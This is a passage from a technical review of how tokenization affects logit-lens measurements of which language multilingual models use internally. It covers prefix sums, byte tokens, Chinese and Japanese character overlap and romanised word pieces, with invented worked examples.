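The two-token word is 32,000 times less probable than the one-token word only because the tokenizer splits it. The figures are approximate because other token sequences can spell the same word, but these are longer and add very little probability. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the gap for a two-token word would be 12.5 nats.

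### Early layers and the uniform case

The lens output in the first half of Llama 2's layers is nearly uniform, which is close to this case. If a researcher scored whole words at those layers by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens, a two-token word would have a log-probability about 10 nats lower than a one-token word, whatever the hidden state represented.

Most published graphs would not show this gap, because both probabilities are too small to distinguish from zero. The gap would matter to a researcher who plotted logarithms or took the ratio of two languages' probabilities. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, avoids such layers by analysing only the last ten. It says that training does not prepare intermediate hidden states for the final unembedding matrix, which can make lens readouts poorly calibrated, especially in early layers.

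If the logit lens gives every token the same probability, each language's total probability equals its share of the vocabulary, so Chinese would get about 2% in Llama 2 for any prompt. Qian and Scherrer report early readings that fit this pattern. Latin-script tokens had close to 50% of the probability through layer 15 when the target was Norwegian, and Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% through layer 23 even when the target was Russian. A nearly uniform output would produce steady totals like these, but confirming that explanation would require comparing them with each script's share of that model's vocabulary. A Latin lead in those layers is therefore weak evidence about the model's latent language.

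However, the lens puts most of its probability on a few tokens at the layers where English leads, so the uniform case is a poor guide to those layers. Neither the 10.4 nats nor the zero for a perfect model applies to such an output.

### From final outputs to middle layers

The bias was measured in the final outputs of English models, so applying it to the middle layers of a multilingual model is an inference. One reason to expect it to carry over is that the lens uses the same unembedding matrix as the last layer, so any advantage a whole-word token gets from its row in that matrix may appear at any layer where the lens is applied. But some of the bias could come from the layers' own computation as the model predicts the next token, and a middle layer might show more or less of it.

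The estimate is also an average for strings near the cutoff, so the effect on a particular word can be larger or smaller. Lesci and colleagues think the estimate probably also holds further from the cutoff, because average log-probability hardly changed with rank on either side.

If the 1-nat figure did carry over, it would be large enough to change which language leads. For example, if a hidden state supported an English word and a German word equally, but only the English word was a token, an English reading of 30% would correspond to a German reading of about 11%. Dividing the English values in a published curve by 2.7 would not correct it, however, because the bias is a difference between average logarithms. Latent-language studies usually average the probabilities themselves, and a few prompts with very high readings can dominate that average. Many of those studies also count only the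 first piece of a split word, which can raise its reading.

Missing tokens and split words cannot explain the English lead over Chinese in Llama 2, because all the test words in that comparison were single tokens. They may contribute to the English lead over German, French and Russian, where Wendler and colleagues had to include many split words.

### The search for a direct test

A direct test would change only the vocabulary and then use the lens to compare English with another language. Comparing different words within one model is not enough. For example, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares how often a related method, the J-lens, ranks the right token in its top ten for single-token concepts and for the first tokens of multi-token concepts. The 103 single-token items and the 2,400 multi-token items come from different test sets, so a difference between the two rates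 could reflect the concepts as well as the tokens.

*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) comes closer. The study trained bilingual models on English and a partner language, using vocabularies of 64,000 tokens that covered 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages. The more languages a vocabulary covered, the fewer tokens it had for the partner language. The study then measured how well the hidden states of sentences matched those of their translations. For English and German, the match first reached 0.90 at layer 10 with the 2-language vocabulary, layer 11 with the 5-language one, layer 12 with the 20-language one and layer 13 with the 419-language one.

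They also applied the logit lens to the prompt "The capital of France is:" in four partner languages. In all four, the correct answer appeared in earlier layers with the 5-language vocabulary than with the 419-language one. This is evidence that having more tokens for a language changes what the lens shows and at which layer. But it comes from a single prompt, and "Paris" is the answer in both German and English, so the lens cannot show which of those two languages the model favours.

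A better test could use the 14 models that Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained for *TokSuite*. The models have about a billion parameters each and share the same design and training sources, but they use different tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Their training text contained 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Running the logit lens on the same Chinese and English words in all 14 would show how far the English reading depends on the vocabulary.

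## Counting a word by its first token

A word that the vocabulary splits has no single probability for the lens to return. For such words, Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. If w is the correct word in language ℓ and Start(w) is the set of those tokens, the language probability is

P(language = ℓ) = Σ_{t ∈ Start(w)} P(t | h)

Start(w) contains every token that spells the beginning of the word or the whole word, with or without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian words, it also contains the token for the first byte of the first character's UTF-8 encoding.

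Llama 2's vocabulary has eight tokens that can start "flower". Three have no leading space ("f", "fl" and "flow") and five have one ("f", "fl", "flo", "flow" and "flower"). Only two tokens can start 花, its own token and the token for its first byte.

This list includes the whole word "flower" only with a leading space, so a model writing it after the quotation mark in a translation prompt would normally begin with "flow", "fl" or "f". The sum therefore matters even for English words that count as single tokens.

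Sometimes the lens's top token is only a fragment of a word. When Zhong and colleagues had Llama 2 translate the French "préparation" into Chinese, the middle layers favoured "prepar" with a leading space. A count of whole words would record no English here, but the prefix sum counts "prepar" towards "preparation". The missing accent rules out the French source word, but the Spanish "preparación" also starts with "prepar".

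The sum is not the probability of the word itself. Leaving aside longer tokens such as "flowers", that probability is

P(w) = Σ_{t ∈ Start(w)} P(t) · P(rest of w | t)

The second factor is the probability that the model completes the word after starting it with t, and it equals 1 when t is the whole word. First-token matching treats this factor as 1 for every t. The prefix sum is therefore an upper bound on the word's probability, and the probability of the whole-word token alone is a lower bound. A single lens reading cannot narrow this range because it covers only the next token.

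### Three counts of one distribution

Suppose the lens gives these probabilities at a middle layer when the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur". The numbers are invented.

| Token | Probability | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| 花 | 0.30 | Chinese |
| first byte of 花 | 0.02 | Chinese |
| "flower" with a space | 0.16 | English |
| "flow" with a space | 0.01 | English |
| "flo" with a space | 0.01 | English |
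| "fl" with a space | 0.02 | English |
| "f" with a space | 0.02 | English |
| "flow" | 0.08 | English |
| "fl" | 0.09 | English |
| "f" | 0.05 | English |
| all other tokens | 0.24 | neither |

A researcher could count only the whole-word token, only the standard first token, or all prefix tokens. The standard first token is the one the tokenizer would use to begin the word. For example, if "flower" follows a quotation mark and the tokenizer splits it into "flow" and "er", the standard first token is "flow".

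| Method | English | Chinese | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word token only | 0.16 | 0.30 | Chinese |
| Standard first token only | 0.08 | 0.30 | Chinese |
| All prefix tokens | 0.44 | 0.32 | English |

The English reading ranges from 0.08 to 0.44 for the same hidden state. English leads only in the last row, because the English probability is spread over eight tokens while almost all of the Chinese probability is on one.

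The seven English fragments have a combined probability of 0.28. That lead is real only if the model would complete them as "flower" more than about half the time (the threshold is between 50% and 57%, depending on how often the byte token leads to 花). If the model would usually complete them as other words, the first row is closer to the truth.

The three methods give nearly the same result when one whole-word token has most of the probability and is also the first token the tokenizer would use for the word. They differ most when the lens spreads its probability over fragments, which is more likely for words without a token of their own.

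### Credit for other words

A prefix token can begin many words, but the sum counts all of the token's probability toward the chosen word. The token "f" also begins "fire" and "for", and both "f" and "fl" begin the French source word "fleur". In the invented example, the four tokens that "flower" shares with "fleur" have a combined probability of 0.18. Without them, English falls to 0.26 and Chinese leads again with 0.32.

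The original study's filter does not prevent this overlap because it compares the English word only with the answer in the target language, here Chinese. "Fleur" therefore stays in the prompt as the word to translate.

Wendler and colleagues have evidence that the source word caused little trouble. In the captions to their translation graphs, they say they omitted the input language because its probability is "zero throughout". If they calculated the French probability with the same formula, "f" and "fl" must have had almost no probability, since both would count toward "fleur". Those two tokens then could not have added false credit for any word, including "fire", and the English reading would have to come from more specific tokens such as "flower".

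However, the remark cannot be true of every word. A French word spelled the same as its English translation has the same prefix tokens, so under this formula the two readings would always be equal. Either the value was only close to zero on average, or the researchers handled shared tokens differently for the input language. The remark also does not cover the repetition and cloze tasks, which have no separate source language.

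A model with weaker translation skills can put a lot of probability on the source word. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and tested its word translation throughout training. At one early stage, up to 56.3% of its outputs were copies of the source word or of an example in the prompt. A subtler error was to copy only the first token of the source word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model copied "irr" and continued with "irréparable" ("irreparable") instead of the correct "erroné".

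A first-token reading at that position would count "irr" as the German word, although the model was about to write a French word with a different meaning. Their model's final translation accuracy was only 32.1%, so such errors are probably rarer in larger models. But the source language may not stay at zero in every model.

### Longer words have more tokens

A word of n letters has n prefixes, or 2n counting those with a leading space, and each one in the vocabulary adds its probability to the word's total. For "flower", eight of the twelve possible prefixes are in the vocabulary. A one-character Chinese word has only itself as a prefix, plus a byte token. "Flower" would therefore tend to get more probability than 花 even if the hidden state were unrelated to flowers.

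The effect is easy to calculate when the lens gives every token the same probability, as it nearly does in Llama 2's early layers. "Flower" then gets 8/32,000, or 0.025%, and 花 gets 2/32,000, or 0.006%. Both would look like zero on a graph. But Bayazit and colleagues also convert the sums into shares by dividing each language's sum by the total for all candidate languages:

q(ℓ) = P(language = ℓ) / Σ_{ℓ'} P(language = ℓ')

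If English and Chinese were the only candidates, English would have an 80% share (8/10) even in a layer with no information about the answer. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw sums in their probability curves, which avoids this problem, but they use the shares to calculate which language dominates and how mixed the distribution is.

Using shares also makes it harder to interpret tokens that count for more than one language. If French were a third candidate in the invented example, "fleur" would get at least the 0.18 from "f" and "fl", which is already counted for English. The three sums would add up to 0.94, although their tokens have a total probability of only 0.76. If the lens put all its probability on "fl", English and French would each have a share of 50%.

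Pooling can also favour other languages over English. A German or Estonian word without its own token gets all its probability from fragments, and short fragments begin more words than long ones. First-token matching could therefore overstate the readings more for Estonian, where almost every test word was split, than for English. The size of Start(w) also depends on the tokenizer. Bayazit and colleagues build a separate set for each model, so two models' readings can differ partly because of the number and length of the available prefixes.

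As a simple control, researchers could calculate the sum for "flower" on prompts whose correct answer is "mountain" or "snow", and subtract the average from the sum on the "fleur" prompt. This would remove the probability that common fragments get regardless of the concept, but not the probability that belongs to "fleur", because that appears only when the prompt is about flowers.

### Keeping the token sets apart

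The most common remedy is to exclude words whose prefixes overlap. Wendler and colleagues did this, which removed more than half of the French answers. That left 162 prompts for translation into French from the other non-English languages, compared with 353 for translation into Chinese.

German lost far fewer words, perhaps partly because German nouns begin with a capital letter. If the filter was case-sensitive, the German "Ball" and the English "ball" would share no prefix token, and the word would pass. A capitalised "Ball" in the lens output could still be English, for example as the first word of a sentence.

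The words that fail this test may also be the easiest for a model to translate. Körner and colleagues grouped word pairs by how many tokens they share. Their model first learned pairs with identical tokens, then pairs that shared some tokens, and began to translate pairs with no overlap only after about 11 billion training tokens. These results concern accuracy during training, not latent language, but they suggest that the filter also changes the difficulty of the task. Körner and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on frequent, simple nouns to the need for unique first tokens. Their own list has 40 nouns, 40 verbs, 25 adjectives and 20 adverbs, and allows identical translations in the test questions.

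Dumas and colleagues made the rule stricter. Their prompts involve two concepts, because they copy hidden states from one translation prompt into another, and they track each concept in several languages. Each concept has a set of tokens in each language, and no two of these sets may share a token. A program goes through pairs of concepts in random order, skips any pair whose sets overlap, and stops when it has 200 pairs.

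How strict this rule is depends on which prefixes count. The paper's example uses the concepts BOOK and LEMON, with Italian as one of the languages. "Libro" and "limone" both start with "li", so this pair would fail if the sets included every short prefix. Leaving out very short prefixes keeps more words but loses any real probability the model puts on those prefixes.

If the sets share no tokens, no token counts twice, but a token can still begin an untracked word. For example, "F" could appear only in the set for "flower" when the model is about to write "fire".

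Studies that add up probability over large parts of the vocabulary can remove shared tokens instead of words. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of how to steer models toward a chosen language, compares the total probability of Hindi, Spanish and English tokens. It assigns zero weight to digits, punctuation, acronyms and pieces of widely used names such as "Google". It also calls for repeating the measurement after randomly removing 10–20% of a language's tokens, to check that the result does not depend on a few of them. This check would also help with prefix sums, where one short token can contribute much of the total.

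For closely related languages, Qian and Scherrer use an even narrower set, counting only characters that one language has and the other lacks. These totals stayed flat until layer 24, while the total probability of Latin script began to rise at layer 16. The delay may show that the model settles on the exact language late. But the method excludes words with no distinctive character, so it misses some of the evidence for a language.

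### Synonyms and thresholds

Counting one translation per language creates the opposite error, because the model may be about to write another correct word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that accepting synonyms might have raised the success rate on their Estonian cloze task. Dumas and colleagues added synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by concept. For example, they accept both "Katze" and "Kater" ("tomcat") as German for "cat". Both words can begin with the token "Kat", which the set of accepted tokens includes only once.

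Including synonyms recovers missing probability but also adds tokens to the sum. If one language has a longer synonym list than another, its total is more likely to include probability from unrelated words. Dictionary coverage probably varies between languages. Dumas and colleagues note that BabelNet has no definition for some concepts in some languages, and its synonym lists may have similar gaps.

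Word lists of equal length can still favour one language. Adding "bloom" and "blossom" to "flower" brings in a new group of tokens, beginning with "b" and "bl". Adding 花朵 ("blossom") and 花卉 ("flowering plants") to 花 may bring in none, because both words start with 花. The imbalance can also favour languages other than English. The French list for a shop contains "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique", but "commerce" and "boutique" are also English words. If the English list contains only "shop" and "store", the token sets may pass the collision test, yet an English "boutique" in the middle layers would count as French.

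Trinley and colleagues describe this word set as minimising token overlap. But their 13 languages make 78 pairs, so overlap is harder to avoid than with two or three languages.

The effect of their 0.1 threshold against false matches depends on whether it applies to single tokens or to a language's total. If it applied to single tokens in the invented example, it would remove every English fragment, leaving English with 0.16 and Chinese with 0.30. If it applied to totals, both languages would pass and English would keep its lead of 0.44 to 0.32. A per-token threshold tends to undercount languages whose words are split, because their probability is more likely to be spread across tokens in small amounts. A threshold on totals excludes languages with low totals. If five languages had 0.08 each, none would be counted, although together they had 40% of the probability. This matters in a study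 of whether a model uses several languages at once.

Körner and colleagues score every synonym and keep only the one with the highest score at the final layer, instead of adding the scores up. A language with more synonyms still has more candidates, but their scores no longer accumulate. However, the method then tracks that one word through all the earlier layers. If a middle layer favoured "blossom" and the final layer scored "flower" higher, their English score for the middle layer would be too low.

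### When the English answer is also French

None of these remedies works well when two languages share whole words. Zhong and colleagues tested Lucie-7B, a French and English model, on cloze questions. It sometimes gave more probability to the English answers, which they thought was probably because English overlaps with French. Similarly balanced models for Japanese, Chinese and Arabic relied mainly on their own language from the early layers onward and used very little English.

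The problem also affects their scores, which come from whole words. If a French word and its English translation are spelled the same, they have the same tokens, and any scoring method based on spelling gives them the same probability. First-token matching would add to the overlap, since different spellings such as "music" and "musique" also begin the same way.

When the English and French answers are identical, the two languages tie, so these words can explain a high English probability but not an English lead. A lead in the average must come from other words. It could arise when the English answer is also a French word but the accepted French answer is a different one. Suppose the English answer were "commerce" and the French one "négoce", another word for trade. If Lucie gave "commerce" a high probability as a French word, that probability would count only toward English.

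The contrast with the other three models fits this explanation, because Japanese, Chinese and Arabic use different scripts from English. It also fits the possibility that Lucie does use English more, since French and English are closely related and its training data included a lot of both. Repeating the analysis without answers that exist in both languages would help to decide between the two explanations. This would require a full list of French synonyms to find cases like "commerce", and the remaining words would be the ones that look least alike in the two languages.

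Researchers can instead keep the shared words and report them separately. Schut and colleagues shade the part of each English result that comes from words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, because they cannot tell which language the model is using in these cases. Mandarin does not have this problem. When their models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, so shared spelling cannot account for all the English they found.

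*LinguaMap* (2026) instead joins the decoded tokens into whole words and uses a program to estimate each word's language from its letters. The program returns probabilities that add up to one, so an ambiguous word can count partly toward each language instead of fully toward both. But the program uses only spelling, and "commerce" is spelled the same in French and English, so the estimate can't show whether Lucie was using the French or the English word.

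## Chinese, Japanese and other non-Latin words split into characters or bytes

Some words are written the same way in Chinese and Japanese, which causes the same problem as shared spellings in French and English. Many tokenizers also split Chinese and Japanese words into single characters, and rarer characters into bytes, so the first token may reveal very little about the word or its language.

### Words, characters and bytes

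A tokenizer can represent a Chinese or Japanese word as one token, one token per character, or several byte tokens per character. The table gives an example of each. LLM-jp-3 was trained on similar amounts of Japanese and English. Each byte is written in hexadecimal, as two digits from 0 to F.

| Splitting | Word | Vocabulary | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 準備 (Japanese for "preparation") | LLM-jp-3 | 準備 |
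| One token per character | 中文 ("Chinese") | Llama 2 | 中, 文 |
| Byte tokens for a character | 哲学 ("philosophy") | Llama 2 | E5, 93, B2, 学 |

Llama 2 splits most of the 6,763 characters in mainland China's standard character set into byte tokens. But the characters that have their own token are mostly common, so a smaller share of the characters in ordinary text are split.

UTF-8 writes almost every Chinese character as three bytes with this pattern:

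1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx

The x's stand for the 16 binary digits of the character's number in Unicode, the international list of characters. The number of 花 is 82B1 in hexadecimal, usually written U+82B1, and the character's three bytes are E8, 8A and B1. The first byte contains only the first of the number's four hexadecimal digits, the 8. Every character from U+8000 to U+8FFF therefore begins with E8. That range has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 code points, or positions in the list.

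In UTF-8, 花 ("flower") is encoded as the three bytes E8 8A B1. Other characters that start with E8 include 茶 ("tea") and 血 ("blood"), which both Chinese and Japanese use, as well as 語, the Japanese form of the character for "language", and 语, its simplified Chinese form. So E8 identifies neither the word nor the language. The second byte, 8A, narrows the choice to 64 code points, and the third, B1, identifies 花.

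Every character in the main block of Chinese characters begins with one of six bytes, E4 to E9. Among the answers in the "fleur" prompt, 德, 座 and 山 all begin with E5. This doesn't affect first-token matching in Llama 2, which has a token for each of them. In a vocabulary without those tokens, it would give a model about to write 山 ("mountain") full credit for 座 ("seat"). The overlap is worse for Indian languages. The byte E0 begins every character in the main Unicode blocks for Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, as well as every Thai character.

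The first byte of 花 probably adds little to the Chinese probability that Wendler and colleagues measure, because the model can write 花 with its own token. If a character has no token, the model must start with its first byte, and the measured probability is then that of any of the about 4,000 characters that share that byte.

In the lens plot that Zhong and colleagues published for "préparation", the expected Chinese answer was 准备, but the plotted token is 0xE5, the first byte of 准 ("0x" marks a hexadecimal number). 山 ("mountain"), 学 ("study"), 大 ("big") and 国 ("country") start with the same byte, so a reader needs the caption to know which word it stands for. The English candidate, "prepar", is almost enough to identify the word.

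This difference could make Chinese appear later than English. A hidden state that represents preparation probably lies near the row for "prepar" in the unembedding matrix, because that token has a narrow meaning. The byte E5 begins thousands of unrelated characters, so the hidden state is unlikely to move close to its row until the model has computed how the answer is spelled. Byte splitting cannot fully explain the order, though, because English also came first when the Chinese answer was a single token such as 花.

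A larger vocabulary does not always prevent characters from being split. According to *The Latin Substrate*, Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into byte-level pieces, while Llama 2, with a vocabulary about a quarter the size, has single tokens for them. The paper's example plot uses Llama 2 13B because the pieces made Llama 3's lens output hard to read.

### Shared characters

Even if every character has its own token, a word's first token is often not enough to tell Chinese from Japanese. The table compares Japanese words with their equivalents in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

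| Meaning | Simplified Chinese | Japanese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| music | 音乐 | 音楽 | 音樂 |
| principle | 原则 | 原則 | 原則 |
| preparation | 准备 | 準備 | 準備 |

The simplified Chinese and Japanese words for "music" both start with 音, and those for "principle" both start with 原. If the tokenizer splits the words into characters, the first token is the same in both languages and drops out of the comparison:

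P(音乐) / P(音楽) = [P(音) · P(乐 | 音)] / [P(音) · P(楽 | 音)] = P(乐 | 音) / P(楽 | 音)

Only the second character distinguishes the two languages, and the lens can read it only after the model has received 音 as input. The words for "preparation" are easier to separate because their first characters also differ, even in the first byte, which is E5 for 准 and E6 for 準.

Unequal splitting creates a different problem. Suppose a vocabulary has a token for the Japanese word 音楽 but splits the Chinese 音乐 into characters. If a study counts every token that could begin a word, 音 counts toward both languages, and the whole-word token counts only toward Japanese:

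P(Japanese) = P(音) + P(音楽) ≥ P(音) = P(Chinese)

The Japanese reading can then never be lower than the Chinese one, whatever the hidden state contains. The reverse holds for a vocabulary that has 音乐 as a token but splits 音楽.

Traditional Chinese complicates the comparison further. Most Japanese characters have a Chinese counterpart, but *Chinese Characters Mapping Table of Japanese, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese* (Chu, Nakazawa and Kurohashi) describes the relation between the two sets as quite complicated. Across the three scripts, the character for "mountain", 山, has one form, the second character of "principle" has two, and the second character of "music" has three.

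For the "préparation" prompt, LLM-jp-3's middle layers return 準備, which Zhong and colleagues count as Japanese, before the model writes the simplified Chinese answer. But 準備 is also the traditional Chinese spelling, so we can't tell from the spelling alone which language it represents. Japanese is more likely, because it made up nearly half of LLM-jp-3's training data. A prompt with "music" as the answer would be a better test, since the Japanese spelling, 音楽, is not standard in either simplified or traditional Chinese.

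### The 166 word pairs

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same research, explains why the team used two-character words. Words outside a model's main language often need several tokens, and Chinese and Japanese share many single characters. A single character also often has no clear meaning, as with 德 in the "fleur" prompt. Two characters usually make the meaning more precise, but the researchers can then no longer read the whole word from one token.

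The Chinese and Japanese words come from a database that Matsushita, Chen and colleagues describe in *Development and Application of a Database of Japanese Kanji Vocabulary*. The database covers the 20,000 most frequent Japanese words. Half of these are Sino-Japanese, meaning they use Chinese-derived readings of their characters. About 70% of the Sino-Japanese words (7,074) have a Chinese counterpart with the same written form.

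Of these words, 82% also have the same meaning in both languages. The rest have a related or different meaning, so they are unsafe to use as translations. For example, 手紙 means "letter" in Japanese, but its Chinese counterpart 手纸 means "toilet paper". A word list based on spelling alone would include such pairs as translations, so the researchers needed a source that also records meaning.

The researchers selected word pairs with the same meaning but different characters. GPT-4 translated the Japanese words into English and French, and they corrected its mistakes, which left 166 sets of words. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions for the cloze questions. The researchers could check its Arabic translations only to a limited extent, which they suggest may explain the low Arabic readings in models trained for Arabic.

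Word pairs with "different characters" can still share a character. One of the team's examples is "principle", which is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, so only the second character differs. The list therefore needs a score that covers the whole word, and the team multiplied the probabilities of the word's tokens.

A shared first character can still affect that score. If a model is about to write the Chinese word 音乐 ("music"), it gives 音 a high probability. That probability is also a factor in the score for the Japanese word 音楽, so it raises the Japanese score but not the score for the English "music". This could partly explain the finding that Japanese-trained models favour Japanese over English when they write Chinese. Separate results for pairs with a shared first character, like "music", and pairs without one, like "preparation", would show how large the effect is.

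The list also covers only part of Japanese. It excludes words spelled identically in Chinese and Japanese, such as 世界 ("world"). Words written in kana, the Japanese phonetic scripts, do not fit its design either, because they have no Chinese counterpart that differs only in the form of its characters, even though kana would immediately identify a token as Japanese.

### English against everything else

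The overlap is harder to avoid when a study classifies whatever tokens the lens returns instead of looking for known answers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to write its reasoning in Japanese. To test whether this training also changed the layers before the output, the study applied the lens to the first reasoning token on four sets of science, mathematics and programming problems. It then classified the tokens the lens returned as English or non-English.

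In the last six layers, the non-English score averaged 0.34 to 0.57 higher than in Swallow, the Japanese-trained model the developer started from. At the final layer it was close to 1 on every task, compared with 0.16 or less for Swallow. The two models had similar curves through most of the earlier layers.

The study's graphs label this score "Japanese-token preference", but a Chinese token raises it just as much as a Japanese one. This matters because both models descend from Qwen 3, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens. In one example, the developer found mostly Japanese tokens in the new model, but many Chinese tokens in Swallow and Qwen 3. That would be a large difference between the new model and Swallow, but the score doesn't capture it because it only separates English from non-English tokens.

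For the written reasoning, the study used a simpler test that classed a passage as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, the main kana script. This works for passages because nearly every Japanese sentence contains hiragana, but a single token from the lens often contains none.

The study recommends that researchers report either the split between English and non-English or upper and lower bounds for each language. For Japanese, the lower bound could count only tokens with kana, and the upper bound could add all tokens made up of Chinese characters. If kana tokens had 20% of the probability and Chinese characters 50%, the Japanese share would be between 20% and 70%. A range this wide would often make it impossible to tell which language has the largest share.

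### Latin letters that are not English

Reading the lens's output as English has a similar weakness, because Latin letters can also spell words from languages that normally use another script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for such romanised words in the layers of Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Mistral models. In their main example, Llama 2 7B translates the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi as दरवाजा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens sometimes returned pieces such as "w" and "aza" before the Hindi characters appeared.

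To measure how often this happens, the researchers romanised the correct answers with transliteration programs and searched for pieces of them at each step of the output. The pieces they accepted depended on the position:

| Position in the answer | Accepted pieces | Examples for "darwaza" |
|---|---|---|
| First token | the whole word or its beginning, with or without a leading space | "d", "dar" |
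| Middle tokens | any sequence of letters in the word | "r", "waz" |
| Last token | the whole word or its ending | "a", "aza" |

A position counted as a match if at least one accepted piece had a probability above 0.1. The researchers chose this threshold over 0.05 and 0.01 because it best balanced missed and false matches. They calculated the share of matching positions in each of the last ten layers, where they had seen readable romanised pieces.

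They found romanised pieces in six of the seven languages they measured: Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian. In most languages, the share of matches was between 0 and 0.01 at the first token of the answer and up to 0.2 at the last. The increase doesn't come from a longer list of accepted pieces, since a seven-letter word has up to 14 at the first position, counting those with a leading space, and at most seven at the last. But an ending can be as short as "a", which is also an English word, so some of the matches may be accidental.

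Chinese was the exception. Saji and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese characters do not spell out sounds and the models saw a lot of Chinese in training. Tokenisation may also contribute. The researchers adapted their word list from earlier latent-language studies, including the Llama 2 study, in which every Chinese answer was a single token. A single-token answer lacks the later positions where romanised pieces were most common in the other languages.

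They also asked for the same translations in Latin letters instead of the native script, and the answer then appeared one or two layers earlier in the lens. Script therefore affects the layer at which a target language seems to emerge. But the effect was small, and in the translations into Malayalam and Tamil, English still appeared in the middle layers with either script.

### How romanised pieces can count as English

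Romanised pieces probably have little effect on the usual latent-language test, because it uses only the first token of the answer, where they are rare. They can matter more in tests that use later tokens or classify every token by its script.

A test that looks for a known English answer makes this mistake only if the romanised word and the English answer share a token. "Darwaza" and "door" both begin with "d", so that token would count toward English even if the model were spelling the Hindi word. Saji and colleagues discarded any word whose romanised tokens overlapped with those of its English translation, a rule that would exclude "darwaza". Loanwords are the hardest case. One of the study's sample prompts includes बॉल, the Hindi for "ball", which is also spelled "ball" when romanised.

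The mistake is possible with many more words when a test adds up all Latin-script tokens or a person reads a lens plot by eye. In Llama 2 13B, the lens returned "man" as part of the Hebrew "zman" ("time"), "ape" as part of the Greek "agape" ("love") and "bro" as part of the Ukrainian "dobro" ("good"). "Man" and "ape" are complete English words, and only the context shows that they are probably pieces of other words.

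Romanisation does not explain all the English in these plots. When the same model translated "door" into Arabic, the lens mostly returned "door", "gate" and their plurals from layer 20 until about layer 35, when "Bab", the romanised Arabic answer, first appeared. In the original Chinese example, "flower" is not a romanised form of 花 either, which would be "hua".

### A preference for Latin script

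*The Latin Substrate*, a 2026 follow-up by Saji and a different group of researchers, examines how models choose a script. The researchers asked models to write Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. Romanised pieces of the words appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, though neither the question nor the answer used Latin letters. The Malayalam word for "tiger", romanised as "kaduva", appeared in the lens output as "ka", "adu" and "va".

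The pieces were more common than in the translation, repetition and cloze tasks of *RomanLens*, even though a piece now counted only if it was also the lens's top token. Part of the increase may come from the task, because rewriting a word in another script depends on how the word sounds, and a romanised spelling records that sound.

The researchers also changed the script of the output directly. They averaged the hidden states of Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts, did the same for romanised versions, and added the difference between the averages to the hidden states at every layer. This usually switched the script and largely preserved the meaning. Adding the same difference also turned output in other non-Latin scripts, such as Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. The reverse change had less consistent effects on Latin-script languages, sometimes moving Polish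 toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai and French toward Arabic.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions, from one run of the model to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying five heads from a Devanagari run at every step switched the output from Latin letters to Devanagari in all cases, while copying them only at the first step switched it in 36% of cases. The researchers found no similarly small group of heads that produced Latin script.

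They conclude that Latin script has a privileged role in these models, and that a few late components switch the output to other scripts. If so, Latin letters in earlier layers may reflect a default script rather than a default language. The experiments support this only indirectly, since changing the script of the output does not show which language a Latin token in a middle layer belongs to. They are still a reason to report Latin-script and English totals separately.

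### Tokens longer than a word

Vocabularies with many Chinese tokens can also have the opposite problem, where one token contains several words. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, give examples from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Token | Words in it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 也是中国 | 也 ("also"), 是 ("is"), 中国 ("China") | "is also China" |
| 工作需要 | 工作 ("work"), 需要 ("need") | "the job requires" |
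| 作为一种 | 作为 ("as"), 一种 ("one kind") | "as a kind of" |

These tokens appeared when the researchers applied the ordinary logit lens to English prompts. On the opening words of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, the top token for one position at layer 17 was 也是中国, which has no obvious connection with the text. One layer later, the top token at the same position was 最差 ("worst"), which fits the novel's next phrase, "the worst of times". Counting Chinese-script tokens would give both equal weight as evidence of Chinese, although the first looks like noise and the second may reflect the passage's meaning.

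Long tokens can also lower the measured probability of Chinese in a test with known answers. If the expected word is 工作 ("work"), first-token matching accepts 工 and 工作 but doesn't count probability on the longer token 工作需要, even though it begins with the expected word. English also loses some probability when the lens returns "flowers" instead of "flower". Researchers could accept every token that starts with the expected word, but for 花 ("flower") that would include 花生 ("peanut") if the vocabulary has a token for it.

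## Scoring a whole word across several tokens

First-token matching checks only the beginning of a split word. The token 音 could begin the Japanese 音楽 or the Chinese 音乐 ("music"), and only the next token shows which. To score the whole word, a researcher has to combine readings from several positions in the text, and how they do so can change which language scores highest.

### The product method

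Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens, all read at the same layer. For a word with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and a layer i, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, apply the lens at layer i to the last position, and record the probability p₁ of the token x₁.
2. Add x₁ to the end of the prompt, whether or not the lens ranked it first, and run the model again.
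3. Apply the lens at layer i to the new last position, and record the probability p₂ of x₂.
4. Continue to the last token and multiply the results.

P_i(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

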